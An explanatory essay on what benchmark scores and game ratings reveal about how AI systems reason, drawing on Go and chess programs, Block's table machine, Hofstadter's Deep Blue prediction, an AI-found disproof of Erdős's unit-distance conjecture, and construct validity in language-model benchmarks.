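# Whether benchmark performance reveals how AI systems reason in narrow domains

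## Scores, reasoning and how game programs choose a move

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as an exam of olympiad problems, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Playing strength in a game works the same way, with games as the tasks and their results as the scores. In many narrow domains (fields with fixed rules or a fixed subject, such as chess, Go or olympiad mathematics), the best systems are now superhuman, meaning only that they beat the best people on the measure in question. Researchers disagree about how much such a score reveals about the computation that leads from input to answer.

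Two Go programs from DeepMind show that similar ratings can come from different ways of choosing a move. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, searched a large tree of possible continuations using 176 graphics processors. The other program did not search. It ran the board through a neural network once and played the move with the highest probability. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports ratings from a tournament that included both programs, 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan and 3,055 for the other. A gap of 89 points means that the stronger program should take about 63 points out of 100 games, so the two were close in strength, and the ratings alone do not show which one looked ahead.

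### Three questions in one

The question "How does it reason?" combines three questions: what function the system computes (which answer it gives for each input), what procedure it uses to get there, and whether that procedure still works on unusual inputs.

Two chess programs can get the same score on endings by different methods. Many strong programs carry an endgame tablebase, a file that holds the best move for every position with six pieces or fewer, and for some with seven. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that programmers compute it in advance by working backwards through all the endings. A second program might have no such file and instead calculate each six-piece ending through to its result. Both programs would play those endings perfectly, one by looking up moves and the other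 by calculating them, so both would get full marks on a test made only of six-piece endings. With eight pieces on the board, the tablebase has no entry, but the second program can still calculate a move, though perhaps less well.

A score bears most directly on the function a program computes, but it tests only a sample of that function's inputs. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the number of possible Go positions at 10^170, so any tournament covers only a tiny fraction of them. The large number of possible positions in such games does allow one inference about procedure. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks on positions from 10 million games and then had them play people online. Virtually every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so a pure lookup table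 could not have produced the results. This argument is sound, but it rules out only one procedure and leaves many others possible.

A related distinction is between performance, which is what a system does on particular occasions, and competence, which is its underlying ability. Other factors can make that ability look weaker or stronger than it is. Linguists apply the distinction to speakers, who know the grammar of their language but still make grammatical mistakes when they are tired.

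The networks of Ruoss and colleagues show both kinds of mismatch. Their training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, a 100% chance of winning. In a crushing position, several moves therefore tie for first place, and the network may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. The result then hides the network's ability to recognise a won game. Test scores may also overstate ability, because 14.7% of the boards in the ordinary test set also appeared in the training set, mostly positions from the first few moves, and the networks could answer those correctly from memory alone.

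### How an AlphaZero-style program picks a move

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program with the same basic design. Both combine a neural network with search.

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The first, from the part called the policy network, is a probability for each legal move. The second is a value, a single number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The policy network can play on its own if the program runs it once per move and picks the most probable move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network that reaches grandmaster level this way, with a single pass through 15 layers of arithmetic over the 64 squares of the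 board.

Search explicitly examines possible continuations, outside the network. The program builds a tree one visit at a time (a visit is called a "simulation" in the technical papers). Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the program carries the value back up the path. For every move on the path, it updates N, the number of visits so far, and Q, the average of all the values found beneath that move.

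What remains is how the program decides where to step. At each position in the tree it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as likely and the search has hardly visited, and it shrinks as the visits add up.

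In an invented example of one selection, c is 1 and the search has made 36 visits, so the square root of the visit count is 6.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 6 ÷ 26 = 0.14 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 6 ÷ 11 = 0.16 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 × 6 ÷ 2 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The next visit goes to C, although C has the lowest probability and the lowest average. If the new position below C has a value of −0.40, C's average drops to −0.20, its total falls to about zero, and the search goes back to A. If the value is +0.50, C's average rises to 0.25 and its total to 0.45, and C gets more visits. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits when the search ends. If C keeps doing well, it will overtake A in visits, and the program will play a move that its policy network gave a 10% probability.

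The program plays itself with the search switched on. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the share of search visits each move received, and its values come closer to the actual results of the games. The policy network therefore learns to approximate in one pass the output of a search with hundreds of visits. It is trained on that output, and whether it also learns anything like the search's calculation is an open question.

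Much of a game program's strength can come from search. In the tournament that opened this section's Go example, the full AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, more than 2,000 points above the same network without search, which was rated 3,055. The network alone was also well below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. The claim that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman therefore applies to the network and search together. Ruoss and colleagues found a smaller gap in chess, where AlphaZero's policy network was rated 1,777 alone and 2,470 with 400 visits per move.

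A program that plays "without search" may still run its network many times per turn. The strongest searchless player in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues evaluates every legal move separately and picks the best, which takes roughly 30 passes through the network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with one network, which was rated 2374 with a single pass and 2466 when it valued the position after each legal move. The second rating is close to AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 visits, so chess also has two programs that score nearly the same but choose moves differently. Those two ratings come from separate tournaments, but both scales were anchored to the same player, and the margins of error are wider than the difference.

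### What Stockfish does differently

The open-source program Stockfish is usually the computer chess champion. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes the basic method of chess engines as unchanged since Claude Shannon's work in 1950: search the continuations, evaluate the positions at the end of them, and choose the move whose continuation looks best. Engines differ in how the search combines those evaluations.

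Stockfish uses minimax, which values a move by the position it leads to if both sides play their best from then on. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip most of the search. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move lets the opponent take its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better.

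AlphaZero scores a move by averaging its evaluations of the positions it searches after that move. Silver and colleagues, who built it, argued that averaging suits a neural network because many of the network's errors cancel over a large tree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error up to the top. They reported that in a 2017 match against Stockfish, a minimax program, AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and did not lose any of the 100 games.

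Stockfish then judged positions by handwritten features, such as pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. Its developers later added a small, fast neural network, and in version 16.1 they removed the handwritten evaluation. Both programs now rely on networks, but they differ in how they search and in how much computation goes into each evaluation. According to the release notes for version 18, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. In the notes for version 19, the developers claim a further gain of up to 44 rating points.

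### What a rating measures

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the standing of the two on one widely used list in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These are Elo ratings, and their meaning lies entirely in the differences between them. The formula turns a difference into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

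Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, which agrees with the 75% that Silver and colleagues quote in the AlphaGo Zero paper. (The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with *e* where the 10 should be. That version would give 62%, so it looks like a slip.)

A lead of 900 points divided by 400 is 2.25, and 10 to the power 2.25 is about 178. The weaker player's expected score is therefore 1 ÷ 179, or 0.0056, and the stronger player's is 0.9944. Stockfish 16, rated 2935, leads the smallest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, rated 2025, by about this much. Over 100 games, the weaker side should score a little more than half a point.

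That half point could mean a draw about every 90 games or a win every 179, and the rating would be the same. An expected score averages over much more than wins and draws.

A rating averages over opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had a rating of 2895 on the chess site Lichess against people but 2299 against other programs, a large gap of nearly 600 points. The researchers offer three explanations. People resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to play out endings it sometimes mishandles. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. The researchers did not establish which of these explanations matters most.

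A rating also averages over starting positions and time limits. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 on a list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The rating is based on 808,907 games between 562 programs, with opening moves taken from prepared books and one fast time control. Because the pools and conditions differ, comparing 4103 with the 3652 on the other list doesn't show that Stockfish plays the variant better.

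Average scores hide rare weaknesses especially well. Suppose a program always loses from one type of position, which turns up in one game out of a hundred. Against equal opponents, this weakness lowers its score by half a point per hundred games, which lowers its rating by about three and a half points. CCRL lists Stockfish 18's rating with a margin of error of 12 points either way, so a drop this small would be undetectable. Yet an opponent who knew how to steer every game into that type of position would win them all.

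A second benchmark can help, but it can also make the results harder to interpret. Ruoss and colleagues tested their players on 10,000 chess puzzles and gave credit only for complete solutions. Leela's policy network, used alone, solved 88.6%, and their own smallest network solved 88.9%. In tournament play, Leela's network was rated 2292 and theirs 2025. Both are sensible measures of chess play, yet the two networks are nearly equal on one and 267 points apart on the other. Puzzles come from positions where something decisive is available, which isn't true of most positions in a game.

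### Language models and their written steps

Much of the argument about scores and reasoning concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. A language model plays chess by writing the next move after a record of the game so far, and it plays far below engine level. Ruoss and colleagues list one of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with a rating of 1755 against programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. In other fields, such as mathematics, these models score much higher, and many write out a chain of thought, the text that comes before the final answer. A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so written steps can carry intermediate results forward.

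A language model's chain of thought may be the procedure that produces its answer, or the model may reach the answer by another route and write a plausible derivation alongside it. The text alone is not enough to tell which. A search tree is closer to being the procedure itself, because its visit counts determine which move the program plays. A single pass through a chess network produces no text, only many thousands of numbers. Researchers try to interpret these numbers with probes, which decode the network's internal activity, and interventions, which alter it.

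## The view that performance is the evidence that counts

People who hold this view judge a program by its results, as they would a chess player or a mathematician. They think a program that keeps finding good moves in positions new to it has a real ability, and that arguments about how it works internally add little.

### The counting argument

The case starts with arithmetic. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, worked out the exact number of legal positions on the full 19×19 board, which is about 2.08 × 10^170. (A position is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point.)

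A Go network of 50 million adjustable 32-bit numbers, for example, takes up 1.6 billion bits. Storing a move, which is either one of 361 points or a pass, takes 9 bits. A file the size of the network could hold at most about 180 million moves, even if it used no space to record which position each move belongs to. That would cover roughly one legal position in 10^162. A network a million times larger would cover one in 10^156.

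This comparison overstates what a table would need to hold, because most legal positions are random scatters of stones that no sensible game would reach. But even if the players had only two reasonable moves at every turn, there would be 2^100 possible games after 100 moves, or about 10^30. Some of them would reach the same position by a different order of moves, but the file is too small by a factor of 10^22, so the overlap would have to be enormous for the table to fit.

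Records of real games also support this view. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by Go professionals and found that 99% of opening sequences were historically new by move 21. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals' moves improved even after move 20, where, the researchers argued, nobody could have memorised the right answer. It is hard to see why this reasoning should apply to professionals but not to programs.

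So a program that keeps winning must hold a compact general procedure, far smaller than a table, that still produces good moves in new positions. The best programs also win decisively. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's is 5,185. If both figures belong to one scale, the best human could expect to score about one point in 1,600 games against it.

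### Turing, Dennett and Block's table

Alan Turing gave the view its best-known form in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it can pass a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and has to work out which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, his 1981 critique of this idea, Ned Block reads Turing as treating a pass as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think in its own way and the judge might identify it by the difference.

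In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) gives a reason to accept such a standard. He argues that the only way to be certain another body has a mind is to be that body, so in practice everyone judges other people by some form of Turing's test. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to current language models. Erika Johnson summarizes their evidence as a series of tiers, from adequate conversation through expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad performance, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the leading models have already passed the conversation and expert tiers, and that few people would pass the breakthrough tier.

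The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a theory of such judgements. An observer who wants to predict a chess program's moves could trace its circuits or study its design. The observer could also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the program as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and expecting it to find a good move. This works equally well for Stockfish and AlphaZero, although they search differently. Dennett held that a system people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and goals, because having them consists in being predictable in this way. But the stance always predicts good play, so it can't predict a blunder, and the observer has to study the program's design to explain one.

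Block objects to this view with the example of a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up its replies. A vast team of programmers lists every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

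Block also gives a chess example, which a colleague told him was a true story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones needs to know only how to move the pieces, yet he is certain to score one point from the two games, and that result alone would put his rating halfway between the grandmasters' ratings.

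An obvious objection to the table machine is that nobody could build it, and Block's own estimate supports this. English has perhaps 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and he supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might take 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that this doesn't matter, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so the machine only has to be conceivable to refute it.

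Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper in 1978, proposed amending the view so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the computation required. Block thought that this conceded his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thought it ambiguous. If an intelligent system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human thinking may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some smaller variant of the table machine might qualify too. (Game programs that use search only postpone the explosion, since the number of continuations still multiplies with each extra move they look ahead.) *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

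Block's argument works against the definition, but it is much weaker against the use of performance as evidence. Anyone who judges a real program knows roughly how much memory it has, and the counting argument relies on that knowledge. A winning record rules out the table only when combined with a limit on size, so even this argument depends on one fact about the inside of the machine. In a small enough domain the table does fit, and the endgame tablebases that chess programs use are table machines that people have built.

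### Bubeck and the unit-distance proof

Many researchers who build AI systems care more about results than about how intelligence is defined. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made their case in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He said the aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up research, and that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to argue that they only do it because of some mechanism. He also dismissed a critical paper from Apple as out of date.

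The interview centred on a proof that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly 1 unit apart. On a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1. At a spacing of 1/5, each has twelve, because a step of three points across and four up also has a length of 1. At a spacing of 1/65, each has 36. With the best spacing for each *n*, the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1 + C/log log *n*, where C is a constant. The term C/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra term in the exponent must do so for every arrangement.

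OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that ε can be 0.014.

The construction generalises the grid. A grid point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems and let their degree (roughly, the number of independent directions they contain) grow without limit. The points form a lattice in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane. As the degree rises, the number of points and the number of unit-length steps available from each point both grow exponentially. The number of steps per point therefore grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős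 thought impossible.

OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose, was not trained specifically for mathematics, and was given the question in a test on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, one person ran the model and two others verified the result. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a simplified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which also traces where the proof's ideas came from. Several key ingredients were already in the literature, and looking for counterexamples in number systems of this kind had some precedent, but letting the degree go to infinity was new.

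This is better evidence than a game rating in one respect, because nobody had a proof for the model to recite and most experts probably believed the opposite of what it proved. OpenAI adds that a long argument only works if the reasoning holds together throughout. That is true of the written proof, but mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. The model's version used number systems whose degrees are powers of 3, although powers of 2 are slightly simpler to work with. Alon and colleagues had the full proof and extracts from the model's chain of thought, but still call the reason for this choice unclear.

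Bubeck says that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and he supports this claim about process by pointing to the chain of thought that OpenAI released. Quanta Magazine notes that the release was a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Bubeck's case for judging models by their usefulness does not depend on whether the model reasons like a human.

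AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is a good precedent for judging AI systems by their usefulness. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is more sceptical than Bubeck, makes the comparison. She says AlphaFold relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody has identified, and that biologists use it because it seems to work. But she also wants systems to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them. Mathematicians don't need that kind of trust in a system that writes proofs, because they can check every line. When nobody can check a prediction in time, people have only the system's record to go on, and that record is the best guide when the new case resembles the old ones.

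### Why a general procedure can still fail

The counting argument does little to establish which procedure a system uses, as an invented example shows. Two short programs add 20-digit numbers. One uses the ordinary school method. The other uses the same method but drops any carry that has to pass through seven consecutive columns in which the two digits add up to nine.

There are 10^40 possible questions, so practically every question in a test will be new, and neither program has room to store a table of answers. Both programs are compact and general. On random questions, the faulty program fails about once in 1.7 million, so a test of 100,000 questions has only about a 6% chance of catching the fault. But anyone who knows about the fault can trigger it by asking for 99,999,999 + 1.

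A perfect score on that test would show that a program has a general procedure for addition. It would not show which of the two procedures the program has, or where the faulty one fails, because both give the same answers to almost every question the test is likely to contain. Using new questions doesn't solve this, since a new question can still be like all the others in the respect that matters.

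The same is true of Go, where even a million games would cover only the kinds of positions those players tend to reach. A long run of wins does put an upper limit on a program's likely rate of losing. A program with a 0.3% chance of losing each game would win 1,000 in a row only about 5% of the time, so a program with such a run probably loses less than 0.3% of its games. But the limit applies to games against similar opponents playing in similar ways, not to games against someone looking for a weakness.

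A defender of the performance view can answer that 99,999,999 + 1 is a test question too, so a narrow test can be fixed with a wider or more hostile one, without inspecting the system's internals. That is a fair reply, but it requires testers to know what to ask. A programmer who reads the faulty adder's code will see at once which sum exposes the fault, while a tester who sees only its answers could try a million random sums without finding one that does.

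Testers can do better when they have a particular rival explanation in mind. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do more than reproduce surface patterns in text. The researchers described invented languages whose rules run against those patterns, gave no sample outputs, and collected 50 answers for each model and rule. A model that relied only on familiar word patterns should have drifted back towards ordinary text. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions instead, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers call this an existence proof that models can form some abstractions from meaning, but they do not identify the abstractions.

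## The view that a score leaves the process open

Sceptics about benchmarks usually accept that a high score shows that a system can do something, but deny that it shows how the system does it, because very different procedures can produce the same score. Their best-known example comes from chess, where a well-informed prediction failed.

### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. The psychologist Eliot Hearst, a former captain of the US Chess Olympic team, had persuaded him that a program could not match the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract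 concepts.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). It won by search, and could work through 200 million "if I do this and he does that" calculations a second, according to the Washington Examiner. But it could only produce the next move. The computer scientist Ernest Davis notes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue couldn't answer questions such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

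Hofstadter started from the reasonable premise that strong human players seem to depend on patterns and concepts, since no person can calculate billions of continuations. He then wrongly assumed that any player needs what people need to play well. To justify that step, he would have had to show that a narrow program with a fast search could not play well, and he underestimated how strong such programs would become.

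Anyone who had applied Hofstadter's rule in 1997 would have concluded that Deep Blue had general intelligence. People who knew how the program worked could see that this was wrong. People who build a neural network know how they trained it but usually don't know what procedure it learned, so they can't correct a bad inference from its score in the same way.

Deep Blue showed that championship chess doesn't require general intelligence, but it would be a mistake to infer that strong chess requires fast search, since one of Leela's networks now plays at grandmaster level with a single pass per move. Deep Blue also showed nothing about how people play chess. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, adding that its play reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

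Davis, writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match, thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploited them. Davis expected later programs to overcome this, but he maintained that a reasoner who can abstract is far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. Deep Blue won the 1997 match, as his prediction about chess had suggested, but that result didn't test his broader claim about abstraction.

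When the procedure was known, people still disagreed about whether to call it thinking. Stanford University announced an October 1997 symposium whose speakers included Monroe Newborn, who held that programs like Deep Blue are "thinking" when they play, and Hearst, who had written critically about computer chess.

### A test with five useful questions

A score supports one account of a system's procedure over another only so far as the two accounts predict different scores. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

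odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the score under account A ÷ chance of the score under account B)

If the score is equally likely under both accounts, the odds stay where they were, however high the score is.

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 100 questions with four options each. One system reasons through the questions as the examiners intended. Another uses a shortcut, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the question. The shortcut happens to give the right answer to 95 questions, and the reasoning system gets the same 95 right. The other five questions are hard. The reasoning system has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The shortcut doesn't help with these, so the second system guesses and has a 25% chance on each.

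| Score | Chance under reasoning | Chance under the shortcut | What the score favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.03% | 23.7% | Shortcut, 742 to 1 |
| 96 | 0.6% | 39.6% | Shortcut, 62 to 1 |
| 97 | 5.1% | 26.4% | Shortcut, 5 to 1 |
| 98 | 20.5% | 8.8% | Reasoning, 2.3 to 1 |
| 99 | 41.0% | 1.5% | Reasoning, 28 to 1 |
| 100 | 32.8% | 0.1% | Reasoning, 336 to 1 |

Here, a score of 97 is evidence for the shortcut, even though it is high. The 95 shared questions don't help distinguish the shortcut from reasoning, because both systems would have answered them correctly. Even after a score of 98, someone who began by thinking the shortcut three times as likely as reasoning would still give the shortcut a 56% chance.

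Real systems also make careless mistakes. If both systems slip on one in twenty of the shared questions, a total of 93 has a 13.6% chance under reasoning and a 15.1% chance under the shortcut, so it is almost no evidence either way. The individual answers could still be strong evidence. If all seven errors were on shared questions, the system must have got the five hard ones right, and the odds would again shift by a factor of 336 towards reasoning. Publishing the system's answer to each question would therefore help more than adding another hundred questions of the shared kind.

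Even a perfect score is evidence only against this shortcut. Another shortcut might also work on the five hard questions, and a system using it would then be at least as likely to get a perfect score as one that reasons. Block's table machine is the extreme case, since it has a sensible reply to everything. Considering the right alternative explanation also doesn't help if one then dismisses it. Hofstadter considered search but thought it had almost no chance of producing a champion.

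Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) make a similar point in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, arguing that a measurement supports a further conclusion only when combined with assumptions. They say a score is a good estimate of average performance on new questions if the test questions are independent of the system, are drawn at random from one population of questions, and are numerous enough. A test of the system with the shortcut could meet all three conditions, and the system would still score about 96% on new questions of the same mix. Any larger claim, such as that the system has a general ability, needs further assumptions that somebody has to state and defend.

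### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with people, because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for claims about that construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955, and later writers have divided it into parts in slightly different ways.

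A benchmark has content validity if its questions cover every important aspect of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good result doesn't predict how a language model will do with larger numbers.

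A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores on tests of different abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why both matter. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a history quiz, there is little reason to say they measure mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

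Criterion validity means that scores predict an outcome outside the test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses a language model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. That person needs evidence that models with higher scores fill in tax forms better.

These checks are useful because rival explanations of a score often predict different results on them. For example, a system that relies on a trick for multiple-choice questions should do as well in history as in mathematics. But a system with a shortcut that worked on every mathematics benchmark and nowhere else would pass both the convergent and the discriminant check. The checks therefore rule out many shortcuts but don't identify the procedure the system uses.

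Many benchmark designers don't make a case for validity. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these and found a weakness in nearly every paper. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

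Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact matching compares the answer with a key and ignores how the system reached it. Yet 18.5% of the benchmarks were about reasoning, and Bean and colleagues hold that for many abilities the process matters as much as the answer.

The exact percentages call for some caution. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The criticism in its worked example is fairly mild. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people extend its results to "logical reasoning".

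### Maps of abilities and hidden factors

Freiesleben wants designers to have a theory of the ability before they write any questions. He recommends a nomological network, which describes how an ability relates to other abilities and to observable tasks. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from those relations.

Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human abilities. It treats reasoning as a composite of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or solving a syllogism, and links reasoning to working memory. Designers would write a benchmark for each task and use a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score. They would then check, across many models, whether that score rises with working memory and is unrelated to an ability such as emotional intelligence. If the results don't fit, either the benchmarks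 or the theory must be wrong, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom set a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This standard is much closer to the question of how a system reasons. Freiesleben thinks it is too demanding for language models, because studies of their internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. He concedes that a good fit with the map doesn't meet Borsboom's standard, though he argues that any real causal structure would also produce systematic correlations. So a network can make the claim "this model is good at reasoning" meaningful and testable while leaving open what the model computes.

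Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to extract abilities from existing scores. Psychologists usually do this with factor analysis, which models each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. With language models, it tends to produce one dominant "ability" that largely tracks model size. Kearns's data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from Boolean logic to spotting sarcasm. In these data, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared.

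Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes a model's size as an influence on the hidden abilities and relates ability to score by an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off at full marks. These changes replace the dominant factor with two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%. The curve seems to account for most of this difference, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split. All three factors still correlate with size.

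Kearns also left out each task in turn and used the abilities estimated from the other 18 to predict how the top-scoring fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method that ignores errors specific to one task. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns's method may summarise scores better, but this test doesn't establish that. Either way, its factors are patterns across thousands of models, and two models with identical factor scores could compute their answers differently.

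### Fodor's case against inferring general ability

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability. Fodor observes that machines have repeatedly proved theorems and played chess and Go without the flexible intelligence people need for these tasks. Benchmark designers who choose questions because people find them hard are therefore repeating Hofstadter's mistake. *FrontierMath*, which presents a set of new problems written by mathematicians, says that they demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replies that this may be true for people but is an open question for language models, especially since the answers are numbers and nobody scores the reasoning.

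He also argues that a benchmark becomes less informative once developers try to raise their models' scores on it. Coaching raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test, but the test then predicts their performance on other tasks less well. Developers can adapt a language model far more thoroughly than a coach can adapt a person, because they control its design and training data.

Fodor also cites the pattern of scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, while language models scored about the same on both sets. He infers that the models probably answer differently from people, and suggests they may rely on superficial rules of thumb. The pattern supports the inference that the process is different, but it doesn't show that the process is superficial, since a system with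 sound methods and a very broad memory might also find different questions hard from the ones people do.

Fodor goes further and claims that language models lack robust reasoning, and that the newer "reasoning models" are only "matching and mimicking" steps from their training data. He wrote this in February 2025, when there was very little independent testing of those models. This part of his case has held up poorly, because the unit-distance proof of May 2026 is hard to describe as mimicry, even though it drew on known ideas.

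His argument about inference still holds because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. But his conclusion that benchmarks are unreliable indicators of general ability needs some qualification. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, so a model that does well on one of these puzzles tends to do well on the others. A score on one task therefore helps predict scores on others, at least among multiple-choice puzzles from one collection.

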